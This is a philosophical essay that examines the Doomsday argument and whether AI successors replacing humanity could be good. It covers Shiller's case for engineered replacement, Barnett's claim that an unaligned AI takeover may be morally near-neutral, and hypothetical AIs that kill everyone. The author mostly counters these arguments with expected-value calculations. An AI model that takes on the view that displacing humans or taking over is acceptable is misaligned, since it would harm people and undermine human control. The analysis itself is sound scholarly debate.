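| After SIA, humans and successors | 0.01% | 50% | 50% |
| After SIA and birth rank, either class | 10% | 45% | 45% |

Radford Neal proves in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that the reference class always cancels out in this way, provided it includes everyone who could have observed what you have observed. The result depends only on how many observers have exactly your evidence, and each of the three futures contains one such observer.

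SIA removes the 99% estimate for early extinction, but also the 82% estimate for replacement. It doesn't make a vast machine future more likely than it was at the start, because your low birth rank exactly cancels the extra weight SIA gives to larger populations.

### The case for SIA

Olum credits the idea to Dennis Dieks, who published it in 1992. According to Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, Dieks has strong reservations about SIA and prefers to say that learning when you live changes the prior probabilities themselves. Ćirković thinks this amounts to SIA when the argument is about numbers of people.

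Olum's main example is a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA alone, your probability for heads rises from 50% to 99% when you learn this. With SIA, you start at 99% for tails, since far more people exist in that case, and end at 50%.

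To decide between these answers, Olum imagines volunteers waiting in a large pool. In the first experiment, the researcher tosses the coin, then picks ten of them at random if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Being picked is strong evidence for tails. In the second, she has promised you a place however the coin lands, so being there is no evidence either way. The Doomsday argument needs our existence to be like the second experiment. But she could promise places to at most ten people, because heads leaves room for no more. If the coin lands tails, the other 990 had no such promise and can't reason as you do. Olum sees no reason to think that any of us had such a guarantee.

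In another version, tails adds 990 chimpanzees to the ten humans, and you know that you are human. Under SSA alone, the probability of heads is 50% if chimpanzees are outside the reference class and 99% if they are in it, so you would have to study the minds of chimpanzees to work out how the coin had landed. Advocates of replacement faced the same difficulty in the previous section, with machines in place of chimpanzees.

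Bostrom rejects the comparison with a pool of volunteers. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, he argues that you are a sample only from the observers who actually exist. SIA would be right if a messenger had picked a possible observer at random and checked whether that person existed, because the answer could have been no, but you could never have learned that you didn't exist. He adds that the best argument for SIA may be that it cancels the Doomsday argument, and that using it for this purpose begs the question.

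### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA concerns a case in which nobody knows their birth rank. Physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe, one implying a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers about a trillion times more likely. Knowing our birth rank would cancel this advantage, but we don't know our place among all the observers in the universe. SIA would even make us certain that the universe is infinite if we gave that any chance to begin with.

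Olum accepts that the philosopher may be right. If a single agreed theory implied many universes, some a trillion times larger than others, nobody would object to the conclusion that we probably live in a large one. He also suggests that a theory might deserve a lower prior the larger the universe it describes. Similarly, if you refuse a stranger's offer of $10 million tomorrow for $1 today, you imply that the chance of being paid is below one in 10 million. But if we applied the same caution to the length of the future, a future with a thousand times as many people would start out a thousand times less likely, which is the same penalty that SIA was supposed to remove.

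Neal separates theories that differ in how densely observers fill the universe from theories that differ in the universe's size. He accepts the philosopher's reasoning for density but thinks no clear conclusion is possible for size. His own proposal, "full non-indexical conditioning", uses neither SSA nor SIA and needs no reference class. You take into account everything you know, including all your memories, but only as the fact that someone with those memories exists. Someone with your memories exists in all three of our futures, so the probabilities stay at 10%, 45% and 45%.

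In *The Noonday Argument*, Brian Lacki finds both sides presumptuous. He points out that nobody starts out believing that a galactic future is 10^20 times more likely than extinction in 2100, and then changes their mind on learning what year it is. But someone who accepts the Doomsday argument is just as overconfident in the opposite direction. If astronomers found a society spread across a galaxy, that person would have to conclude that the data were fake, even if they had thought the chance of a hoax was one in a billion.

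Lacki's point makes it hard to defend the 99% figure with the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment, because anyone who objects to settling questions of physics by reasoning alone should also object to ruling out machine successors that way.

### What if there are many civilisations?

The Doomsday argument can also fail without SIA. Bostrom supposes that you know of a million civilisations with 200 billion members each and a million with 200 trillion each, and that ours is one of them. Most observers live in the large ones, so before considering your birth rank you should expect to live in one. Your low rank exactly cancels that expectation, so the chance that our civilisation will grow large is again what the ordinary evidence suggests.

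This calculation depends on what share of civilisations grow large, which nobody knows. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin used that ignorance to revive the argument in a "universal" form. They argue that if most civilisations were long-lived, nearly all observers would live late in the history of a large one. We live early, so they conclude that long-lived civilisations are probably rare and that ours is probably not one of them.

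Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, work out how strong this effect is. (They disagree among themselves about SIA, and the paper explores what follows if it is false.) Let f be the share of civilisations that are long-lived, and R the number of observers in a long-lived civilisation divided by the number in a short-lived one. The fraction of all observers who find themselves as early as we do is then

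1/(1 + f(R − 1)).

Suppose that a long-lived civilisation contains a million times as many people as a short-lived one (call this ratio R). The chance that a randomly chosen person is born as early in their civilisation as we were is then about one in 500,000 if half of all civilisations are long-lived, but about one in two if only one in a million is. If every fraction of long-lived civilisations from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at first, taking our early birth into account lowers the chance that our own will be long-lived from 50% to roughly 1/ln R, or 7%. In the original Doomsday argument, that chance would fall to one in a million.

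The result is worse if civilisations must survive several independent threats. The table shows what the paper's formula gives when R is one million and every survival rate for each threat is assumed equally likely.

| Number of threats | Chance of a long future before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.02% |

Gerig and colleagues also try models in which a civilisation has an even chance of surviving each of an unknown number of threats. In two of these models, the average is about three threats and the initial chance of a long future is about 40% (the paper prints 80%, but its formulas give half that). In the one where large numbers of threats are extremely unlikely, the chance falls to about 2%. In the other, where the probability declines more slowly as the number of threats rises, it falls to about four in a million when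 R is a billion. It is hard to see what evidence we could use to choose between these assumptions.

These models don't specify what the long-lived civilisations are made of, so nearly all of them could be machine civilisations whose makers died out early. If machines count as observers, the figures don't change, and the 7% is mostly the chance that Earth will produce successors that last. Making the machines more numerous lowers this chance only slowly, and it is still 3.6% with R at a trillion. If machines don't count, a civilisation with successors contains no more observers than one that died out without them. Our early position is then no evidence against such civilisations, and the chance stays at 50%.

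So the choice of reference class still matters, but less than it did for a single civilisation. If machines and humans aided by AI both count as observers and produce civilisations of the same size, the Doomsday argument lowers their chances in roughly the same proportion and so gives machines no advantage.

### Simpson's revival of the argument

Fergus Simpson argues in *Apocalypse Now?* that even SIA does not avoid the Doomsday argument's conclusion. He accepts for the sake of argument that we should expect a universe with many observers, but says that they could just as easily be spread across many small civilisations as a few large ones, and that many small civilisations would make a low birth rank much more common. Suppose ten urns hold twenty balls, numbered from 1 in each urn, and a ball drawn at random is number 3. An arrangement in which five urns contain a number 3 is then five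 times as likely as one in which only one urn does.

His formula gives the same distribution as the version of Gott's rule that counts births. With about 100 billion births so far and 140 million a year from now on, it implies a 13% chance of extinction this century, or about 0.2% a year, and an even chance of surviving about 700 more years. He counts all future observers on Earth, not only *Homo sapiens*, so the limit would also cover successors that qualify as observers.

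Simpson calls settling the galaxy "a science fiction writer's dream". He is more hopeful about the Moon or Mars, provided that no more than about 100 billion settlers ever live there. That would allow an average population of around 10,000 until the Sun leaves its present stage. By the same test, a small community of machines that each ran for a very long time would be much less surprising than a galaxy full of them.

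Whether SIA cancels the Doomsday argument depends on what we hold fixed when we compare universes. Suppose every civilisation has 200 billion members in one universe and 200 trillion in another. Simpson treats the total number of observers as independent of the size of civilisations, so the first universe must contain a thousand times as many civilisations, and a thousand times as many people with your birth rank. If we hold the number of civilisations fixed, the two universes contain equally many people with your rank, and SIA cancels the Doomsday argument as before.

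It seems more natural to hold the number of civilisations fixed, since the number of planets that produce intelligent life presumably doesn't depend on how long that life lasts. Simpson has shown that the self-indication assumption (SIA) doesn't cancel the Doomsday argument under some priors, but he gives little reason to adopt his.

### Could a decision to build successors change the estimate?

If humanity firmly decided to build successors, the prior for replacement in the three-futures example might rise from 45% to 90%, with early extinction still at 10% and the long human future ruled out. Using SSA alone and counting the machines, the probability of early extinction would be 99.1%, the same as before the decision. We would have to conclude that something would almost certainly stop us, however good our plans were.

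*The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001) explores stranger cases of this kind. Adam and Eve, the first two humans, know that if Eve has a child they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them that they can sleep together without fear of conceiving, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence to be the first two of billions. If the ordinary chance of a child were one in ten, and a child would lead to two billion people in all, SSA would lower the chance of a child to about one in nine billion.

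To avoid hunting, Adam then resolves that they will have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. He can now expect a deer. The trick even seems to affect the past. Adam shuffles a pack of cards. Later Eve, who hasn't touched the pack, persuades him to resolve that they will have a child unless the top card is the queen of spades. They should now be confident that it is.

In UN++, an all-powerful world government in the year 2100 faces a series of possible gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of occurring. They would damage human settlements but not destroy them all. The government vows to respond to each burst by founding enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live. If one burst would make the total a thousand times larger, SSA reduces that burst's probability from 90% to 0.9%.

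A government could make the same vow about AI. Suppose that there is a 90% chance of a pandemic that would kill many people but not everyone, and that 200 billion humans will live whether or not it comes. The government promises to build 200 trillion AI successors if the pandemic comes. The chance of a pandemic then apparently drops to 0.9% if these unbuilt machines count as observers in our reference class, but stays at 90% if they don't.

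According to Olum, Bostrom replies that these results are less absurd than they look. People who make the vow may believe that doing so brings about a future without the disaster. But if they don't make it, they can consistently deny that it would have prevented the disaster. The vow affects what they should expect without giving them any physical power. Ćirković defends this partly by arguing that it creates no paradox, because nobody can use the supposed effect to prevent its own cause.

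Olum thinks it is simpler to reject the reasoning, and that seems right. Even if the vow has no effect on germs, a government that trusted the 0.9% figure would stop making vaccines.

The effect also depends on there being few other observers. If observers elsewhere already outnumber those the vow would create by a million to one, keeping the vow would hardly change the total, and your place in history would be almost equally likely with or without the disaster. The same condition applies to the original Doomsday argument.

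In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom went further and abandoned the form of SSA that produces these results. He reasons from observer-moments and allows different moments to have different reference classes. While Adam and Eve are still alone, their reference class may exclude the moments of the billions who might come later, in which case the serpent's calculation fails. We could exclude our successors from our own reference class in the same way, but we could also exclude later humans, so this doesn't favour replacement. Bostrom, who named SSA and did much to defend it, therefore regards the Doomsday argument as inconclusive.

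### The argument in a practical forecast

In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) expects at least 100 trillion future lives if humanity stays on Earth, based on 11 billion lives a century for a million years. Allowing for some chance of space settlement and of digital persons, he estimates about 10^30.

Digital persons are successors whose minds run on computers and who matter morally as people do. Newberry estimates that 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could support about 140 trillion such lives a century. But he assigns digital persons on Earth the same million-year future as biological humans. They make the future far more populous without making it longer, so his estimate does not support premise 3, that replacement lengthens the expected duration of civilisation.

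Newberry gives three reasons for setting the Doomsday argument aside. First, it is controversial, and the self-indication assumption (SIA) would cancel it. Second, the argument implies an infinite expected number of people. Third, it is at most a way of choosing a prior, and we have plenty of other evidence about the future.

The last two reasons apply only to Gott's version. Carter and Leslie start from a prior that already includes all the other evidence, and then update it. After their update, the average of N, the total number of people, can also be small. Gerig and colleagues show that this average equals one divided by the prior average of 1/N, so a large chance of an early end limits it, however large the other possible futures are.

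Suppose someone gives humanity a one-in-six chance of ending at a total of 200 billion people and a one-in-10,000 chance of settling the Solar System, where Newberry expects 10^27 lives. They assign the remaining probability to an Earth-bound future of 100 trillion lives. The expected total is about 10^23 before the Doomsday update and about 1.2 trillion after it. SIA would restore the 10^23. Newberry's conclusion that the expected future is vast therefore depends heavily on his first reason.

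But he doesn't need to be sure of that reason. If he thought SIA and SSA were equally likely to be right and averaged their results, he would still expect half of 10^23 people. Even with only 1% confidence in SIA, he would expect 10^21.

The same averaging applies to the previous section's comparison, in which the successors might fail early. There, the Doomsday argument made the future about ninety times as populous with replacement as without it, provided that we left machines out of the reference class. With equal confidence in SIA and SSA, the expected number of observers is 83 trillion without replacement. With replacement, it is 100 trillion if we leave machines out and 50 trillion if we count them. Leaving machines out therefore now gives replacement only a 1.2-fold advantage, which a modest change in the invented priors could reverse.

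## Is a longer future better if the successors are not human?

The estimates so far count years or observers. These counts alone can't support premise 4, that the continuation of an intelligent civilisation is valuable, because a long and crowded future might contain nothing good. Leslie doubted that computers would ever be conscious, and if he was right, a million years of machine civilisation would contain no enjoyment. If Faggella is right to expect machines to feel bliss, even a short machine future could be better than a long human one.

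### What is a machine year worth?

On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being in it, whoever has it. The expected value of a future is then roughly

value = T × N × p × w,

where T is the number of years it lasts, N is the average population, p is the probability that its members have experiences, and w is how well they fare on average if they do. To measure value in human years, let N be 1 for a population the size of today's and let w be 1 for an average human life. A thousand years of humanity at its present size are then worth 1,000.

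Suppose that equally numerous successors would last for 10,000 years, but have only a 20% chance of being conscious, and would fare 40% as well as humans if they were. Their future is worth 10,000 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 800. It lasts ten times as long as the human future and is worth less. Other invented figures give very different results:

| Future | Years | Population | Chance of experience | Well-being | Value |
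|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Successors | 10,000 | 1 | 20% | 0.4 | 800 |
| Successors, ten times as many | 10,000 | 10 | 20% | 0.4 | 8,000 |
| Successors, brief but crowded | 100 | 1,000 | 20% | 0.4 | 8,000 |
| Successors who suffer | 10,000 | 1 | 20% | −0.1 | −200 |
| Successors who suffer for longer | 100,000 | 1 | 20% | −0.1 | −2,000 |

The brief but crowded future lasts a tenth as long as the human one but is worth eight times as much. Newberry's digital persons would add value in the same way, by making the future more populous without making it longer. If the successors' lives are bad, each extra year they survive makes the total worse.

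The figure of 800 is an average over an 80% chance that the successors' future is worth nothing and a 20% chance that it is worth 4,000. The 0.4 used for w could also be an average, for example over a 70% chance that conscious successors would live as well as humans and a 30% chance that their lives would be as bad as ours are good (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4). Someone who thinks suffering matters twice as much as happiness would put w at 0.1 (0.7 − 0.6) and the value of the future at 200.

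The formula also leaves out anything that might have value without being experienced, such as knowledge. Someone who values knowledge for its own sake would add a term that doesn't depend on p, and would find it easier to welcome machines that feel nothing.

### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

The best-known philosophical case for replacement relies mainly on w. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that we should one day engineer our own extinction to make room for artificial beings with better lives. The argument has five steps.

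1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the faults that spoil human lives, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. If we can make later generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we ought to, even if this changes who those generations are. (Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.)
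4. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and would produce more well-being if we spent them on these beings than on humans.
5. So, once we can make such beings, we should let humanity die out and leave the resources to them.

Shiller takes the first two steps for granted and defends the third by comparing it with a principle most people already accept. It would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate, even though our choice of policy affects who meets whom and when they have children. The people who suffered would not otherwise have existed, so we would not have made them worse off. Shiller argues that the wrong must therefore lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. If so, we also have a reason to choose a future with more well-being over the one we would otherwise have had.

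Shiller adds that nearly every large policy does some good and some harm in the distant future. If only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything. This shows that benefits must count for something, but not that they must count as much as harms. A rule that counted harms three times as heavily as benefits would still allow policies with large enough benefits.

Shiller rules out replacing humans through force or suicide. People would have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Shiller calls this the "good and decent thing" for our species to do but does not claim that it is a duty, and accepts that a right to reproductive freedom may entitle people to keep having natural children.

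Shiller answers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection make lives better. Shiller replies that we could design beings with the most beneficial imperfections, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the right amount of misery. The second is that medicine could perfect humans instead. Shiller replies that starting from scratch would still be easier than repairing bodies that weren't designed for repair, and that humans would still need a lot of food and space. The third is that the world would be poorer without us because we add to its variety. Shiller replies that artificial beings could be even more varied, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

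That last reply weakens the case for extinction. If a token human population would use almost no resources, there is little to gain by removing it, and step 4 supports only a world in which most people are artificial. The pressure on resources also falls if machines can live away from the Earth, because they could leave it to us and use the rest of the Solar System, which has far more energy and material.

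Step 1 assumes we have complete control over what the successors are like, so the argument doesn't support replacement by an AI that takes over against our wishes and that nobody designed to live well. Kulveit warned that it is easy to defend an ideal succession and then treat the defence as if it covered whichever one is coming.

The value of a future here is its duration multiplied by how well its inhabitants fare. Shiller thinks the reason for replacement grows stronger with every generation that would benefit, and that a perpetual utopia would make it very strong. A risk of early extinction weakens it. If the successors would fare twice as well as humans but had a 60% chance of dying out almost at once, the expected value of their future would be about 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 times that of a human future of the same intended length.

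Shiller recognises that readers may take the conclusion as proof that one of the assumptions is false, and suggests three ways this could be so. Artificial minds may be impossible, or we may never be able to know that we have made one. Something about humans may be irreplaceable. Or we may owe very little to future generations, which Shiller regards as an extreme view. Shiller finds the doubt about whether we could know most reasonable, but it leaves the moral question open in case we find out.

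### Would an AI takeover waste the future?

Many people who worry about AI are moved by the size of the future we might lose. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. He supposes that advanced technology could get 10^42 operations a second from each star, and that a human mind needs about 10^17. The supercluster could then run 10^38 minds at once. Each century of delay in settling it would mean the loss of about 10^38 possible lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. If everyone had to be biological, with ten billion people around each star, the loss would still be more than 10^13 lives a second.

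Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, whereas extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The argument applies to any view, utilitarian or not, that adds up what is good in people's lives without discounting, which means giving less weight to later times. Discounting can change the result. At a discount of 1% a year, a thousand years and ten thousand years are both worth about a hundred undiscounted years, so the extra nine thousand add almost nothing. Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually reject discounting, and that a mild form of it would not affect his conclusion.

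Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that this reasoning does not carry over to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave the stars unused, whereas AIs that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation among the stars themselves. Bostrom's own calculation supports this argument, because most of the 10^38 lives in it are those of minds running on computers.

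According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, people now generally use Bostrom's phrase for the value lost when expansion fails or is flawed, rather than when it is delayed. Barnett argues that an AI takeover need not prevent expansion, but his critics can still say that the expansion would be flawed.

A simple calculation shows how flawed it would have to be. Let v be the expected value of the successors' future as a share of the human future's value. Removing one percentage point of asteroid risk saves 1% of the human future's value, but removing one point of takeover risk saves only 1% × (1 − v). Using Bostrom's figure of ten million years for a full percentage point, the delay a utilitarian should accept to remove one point of takeover risk is as follows.

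| Value of the successors' future, v | Delay worth accepting to remove one point of takeover risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million years |
| 0.25 | 7.5 million years |
| 0.9 | 1 million years |
| 0.999 | 10,000 years |
| 1 | none |
| 1.1 | none, because a takeover would be an improvement |

Barnett concludes that, for a total utilitarian, the value of aligning AI with human preferences is very uncertain and plausibly close to neutral. But the stakes are so large that even if the AI successors' future were 99.9% as good as ours, it would be worth waiting 10,000 years to reduce the risk of a takeover by one percentage point. To argue that delay is pointless, Barnett would have to show that the successors' future is at least as good as ours in expectation.

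Some of his readers objected that he had given little evidence for such a strong claim. He answered that the uncertainty is symmetrical, since a machine civilisation could be much better or much worse than ours, and that we should suspend judgement. But suspending judgement does not make v equal to 1. The average depends on which values of v we consider possible, and we can't work those out from our ignorance about the machines. If v is equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 1, its average is 0.5. If it is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 4, its average is about 1.7.

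Barnett also considers the objection that humans are certainly conscious, whereas successors might have only, say, a 70% chance of being conscious. He replies that machines might be more conscious than we are, or better at turning resources into well-being. Under the formula, they would need to be about 1.4 times as good as humans in those respects to make up for the 30% chance that they feel nothing.

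Barnett still thinks it would be terrible for the people alive at the time if AI killed them. But he denies that this would be far worse than all of them dying over the coming decades, as they will without a cure for ageing.

### What exactly does extinction take away?

How far a machine future could make up for human extinction depends on what makes extinction bad. Torres separates the process of dying out from the state of being extinct, and sorts views of extinction into three groups. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it causes suffering or cuts lives short. On "equivalence views", which Torres broadly accepts, nothing else about extinction is bad. "Further-loss views" add that something valuable would be missing afterwards. On "pro-extinctionist views", it would be better if humans no longer existed, although most people who think so oppose killing anyone.

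On an equivalence view, a superintelligence killing everyone would be the worst possible catastrophe because it would have the most victims, and a billion years of happy machines afterwards would not make the killing any less bad for them. If the superintelligence instead persuaded everyone with honest arguments not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, nothing about our extinction would be bad on this view. The length of the machines' future would not affect how bad our extinction was in either case.

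Further-loss views give successors something to make good, but they disagree about what it is:

| What the end of humanity would take away | What successors would need to continue it |
|---|---|
| Future well-being | Consciousness and good lives |
| The chance to complete science | Intelligence and curiosity, perhaps without feeling |
| Beings who act for moral reasons | Moral agency |
| Art, music and jokes | The ability to preserve and make them, and perhaps to enjoy them |
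| The memory of the dead | Records, and some interest in keeping them |

A machine civilisation could therefore make up for one of these losses completely and another not at all. Machines that felt nothing might finish physics, for example, but nobody would be left to enjoy anything. On the total view, only the loss of well-being matters, so replacement is easier to justify than on most other views. If the successors are happy enough and numerous enough, then on this view their well-being would eventually make up for the loss of ours, and their future may be better than ours would have been.

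Whether a pro-extinctionist should welcome AI successors depends on why they want humanity to end. If they think life contains too much suffering, they should welcome only successors that can't suffer. If they object to the damage we do to other species, a machine economy that stripped the planet of its resources would be no improvement.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. This view is close to the equivalence views. In 2003, when about six billion people were alive, Bostrom applied it to extinction. He argued that if extinction took an average of 40 years of life from each of them, it would be a disaster comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

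On this view, the successors' good lives don't count in favour of replacement, however long their civilisation lasts, because nobody is worse off if the successors never exist. A strict version has the more troubling implication that it would not be bad to create machines with miserable lives. Many people who find the view attractive avoid this by treating the creation of miserable lives as bad and the creation of happy ones as neutral. The lives in a long machine future could then make things worse but could not make them better.

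The person-affecting view does not always favour caution about AI, though. Bostrom points out that people alive now might share in an enormously good future if the technology to keep them alive arrived in time, so someone with this view has to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age first. Barnett estimated that if AI could prevent every death, delaying it for ten years would result in about 680 million deaths, roughly 8% of the people now alive. He weighed these deaths against a hypothetical reduction in extinction risk from 2% to 1%. His figures depend heavily on the assumption that AI would end death almost immediately, but they show that a person-affecting case for speed need not place any value on the successors.

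### Would the successors feel anything?

For anyone who values the future for the experiences in it, p matters before anything else in the formula. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system processes information rather than on what it is made of. Shiller gives a common argument for this view. Neurons seem to control everything we do, and artificial parts can do more and more of what neurons do, so a machine with enough of the right parts in the right arrangement would act just as we do. Shiller admits that whether it would also feel as we do is debatable, but thinks there would be considerable pressure to believe that it would.

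Barnett adds that most scientific theories of consciousness do not give biology a special role. In Global Workspace Theory, for instance, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its processes at once, and a computer could presumably do the same. He also notes that many people think octopuses are conscious, though our last common ancestor with them was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in both lines, he argues, it may not be rare, and the demands of a complex environment might produce it in robots too.

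Octopuses suggest that consciousness doesn't need a brain shaped like ours. They are weaker evidence than they seem that a computer could be conscious, because octopuses and humans both have living bodies with neurons that must be kept fed. On a biological view, consciousness depends on those features. A computer that simulated a brain would then not be conscious, just as a simulated storm is not wet, even if it belonged to a society that worked well.

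A copy of a human brain would be the easiest case for a functionalist. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, report that researchers have mapped the central brain of a fruit fly, with about 25,000 neurons and 20 million connections. Researchers have also simulated a worm with 302 neurons, but only recently, imperfectly and for a few kinds of behaviour. A supercomputer has run a model the size of the human cerebellum, with about 68 billion neurons, 600 times slower than real time. Bradley and Saad think detailed emulations of the human brain may be decades away, if they ever arrive.

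If AI replaced us sooner than that, it would probably descend from today's language models, which resemble brains much more loosely. It is hard to tell from these models' behaviour whether they feel anything. They learn from enormous amounts of text in which people describe their feelings, so a model could describe pain convincingly whether or not it had ever felt any. Most of those surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* thought that digital minds are possible in principle, but even if conscious machines are possible, the ones that replaced us might not be conscious.

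We may also never know. In that case p stays somewhere between 0 and 1, and how we should act on that uncertainty depends on the decision. Bradley and Saad hold that an AI deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests of its own. That is a sensible threshold for deciding whether we may hurt or delete it, because we usually lose little by being kind to a machine that feels nothing.

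Replacement carries the risk of wrongly assuming that AI is conscious. If we give the future to machines that feel nothing, we lose every experience that humans would have had. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the successors are conscious, and that if they are, they would live as well as we do. That chance might be enough to forbid torturing them, but 10,000 years of their civilisation would have the same expected value as only 500 years of ours. A chance of consciousness that justifies giving AI some protection therefore does not necessarily justify letting it replace us.

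### Would they create anything good?

Conscious successors could still want things that seem worthless to us. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* discusses a 2018 post in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked when unaligned AI, which does not share our aims, might still be valuable. Christiano noted that AI spreading through the universe could be good either because the AI was carrying out our wishes or because its flourishing on its own terms was good. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control than accept a 10% risk of extinction.

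Christiano doubted that just any AI would be a good successor. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* reports his view that people who would welcome whatever AI chooses to do are comparing it to their children. He thought it equally realistic to compare AI to a company, such as an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe and maximises some strange equivalent of profit.

Christiano did think that some unaligned AIs might be good successors. In his example, we simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show it the real world and give it control. Nobody would have designed these beings to share our goals, but they would have a history of evolution and social life much like ours. He tentatively guessed that successors who were good on their own terms could recover about 25% of the value we would lose by building unaligned AI,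 though he said that more thought might reduce this to nothing or raise it above 90%. At 25%, the table of delays shows that reducing takeover risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of more than seven million years.

The pessimistic case is that human values are complicated and easily lost. We care about love, beauty, fairness, play and much else, and a future that maximised only one of them could be dreadful. It's hard to name any single thing worth maximising. By one standard mathematical definition, random strings of characters are the most complex, so a civilisation that maximised that kind of complexity would fill the universe with noise. On this argument, an AI would need to inherit nearly all our values to produce a future we would recognise as good, and there are many more ways to miss some of them than to inherit them all.

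Barnett thinks this exaggerates how strange the machines would be. They will learn largely from human writing, so human ideas about what matters will probably influence what they want. He also argues that a being with odd goals can still have a good life. A person who longs for a luxury watch enjoys getting one, even though the goal seems fairly pointless from outside. A conscious machine that wanted paperclips could enjoy making them in the same way.

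He concedes that an AI might understand human concepts without sharing human preferences, and this is a serious gap in the argument. A fraudster may understand honesty without valuing it. The watch is also only one part of its owner's life, which probably includes friends, music and food. And a conscious machine might not enjoy success. It might be driven by something more like dread of failure, since a designer who cared only about results would have no reason to prefer either motive.

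Machines might also create other minds to do their work. Pain seems to have evolved because it helps guide behaviour, so an AI with no sympathy for its workers might give them something similar if that made them more efficient. The average well-being of the civilisation could then be below zero even if the AI in charge was content.

Still, human control wouldn't guarantee a good future. Barnett points out that few humans set out to fill the universe with happy beings. When we create large numbers of conscious creatures, such as farm animals, it is usually to use them. He expects that people with obedient AI would mostly spend their wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the machines that served them were conscious would depend on what was cheapest to build, much as in a civilisation without humans.

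Bradley and Saad give a reason to fear that human control would be worse than indifferent. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds in about 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make sure she is safe, the company confines and watches her, tests her in virtual situations that she doesn't know are tests, and alters her goals. Bradley and Saad argue that making an AI like Emma safe could easily involve deceiving it, making it suffer or wrongfully destroying it. Companies could copy such systems cheaply and so repeat these wrongs on a huge scale.

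Suppose humans live as well as they do now, but use a hundred digital workers for every person. If the workers have a 20% chance of being conscious and, if conscious, would have slightly bad lives with a well-being of −0.1, the formula gives each year a value of 1 + 100 × 0.2 × (−0.1) = −1. On the total view, it would then be better if this civilisation ended sooner, even though its humans would be thriving.

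Whether human or machine control is better may depend less on the average person or machine than on a small minority with unusual aims. One critic of Barnett expected most future beings to be created because someone wanted them to exist, not because they were needed for production. If 1% of a civilisation's resources went to creating good lives on purpose, and each unit produced a thousand times as much well-being as it did elsewhere, that 1% would produce about ten times as much well-being as everything else. Human control would then have an advantage if a human-run civilisation were more likely than a machine-run one to include some who had that aim and to let them pursue it. Barnett replies that very few humans are committed to the aim, and that AIs trained on human writing might include some who are.

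Our ignorance about consciousness and values also affects when we should decide. On the total view, delaying the settlement of the stars by a century loses almost none of the future's value, and researchers could use the time to learn which machines would have good lives. The main risk is that some other disaster might end civilisation first. On Ord's figures, the risk from everything except AI is about 1 in 15 per century. If successors built today would have a 20% chance of being conscious, waiting a hundred years would be worth that risk as long as research could raise the chance above about 21.4% (because 0.214 × 14/15 ≈ 0.2). That is a small improvement for a century of research. The calculation assumes that nobody builds the wrong successors in the meantime.

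## What could be wrong with replacement even if the successors live well?

Suppose the doubts about machine experience are unfounded, and the successors are conscious and live as well as we do. On the total view, it is then hard to find anything wrong with replacement. If eight billion successors replaced eight billion humans overnight, and nobody felt any fear or pain, the sum of well-being would be the same the next day. With nine billion successors, it would be higher.

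If AI replaced humanity overnight, most people would think something terrible had happened, even if the successors lived well. Billions of people would have died without agreeing to it, and much of what they cared about would have ended with them. These objections apply however the successors feel, though some depend on how replacement happens.

### Harm and consent

The successors' happiness does not compensate the people who died, because we can compensate someone for a loss only by giving something to that person.

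Rights may give way when enough is at stake, for instance when killing one person is the only way to save a million, but that example doesn't support killing people to replace them with AI. The million would die if we did nothing, whereas nobody would die or be deprived of anything if we never built the successors, because nobody is waiting to be built. The successors therefore have no claim to be created that could outweigh people's claim to go on living.

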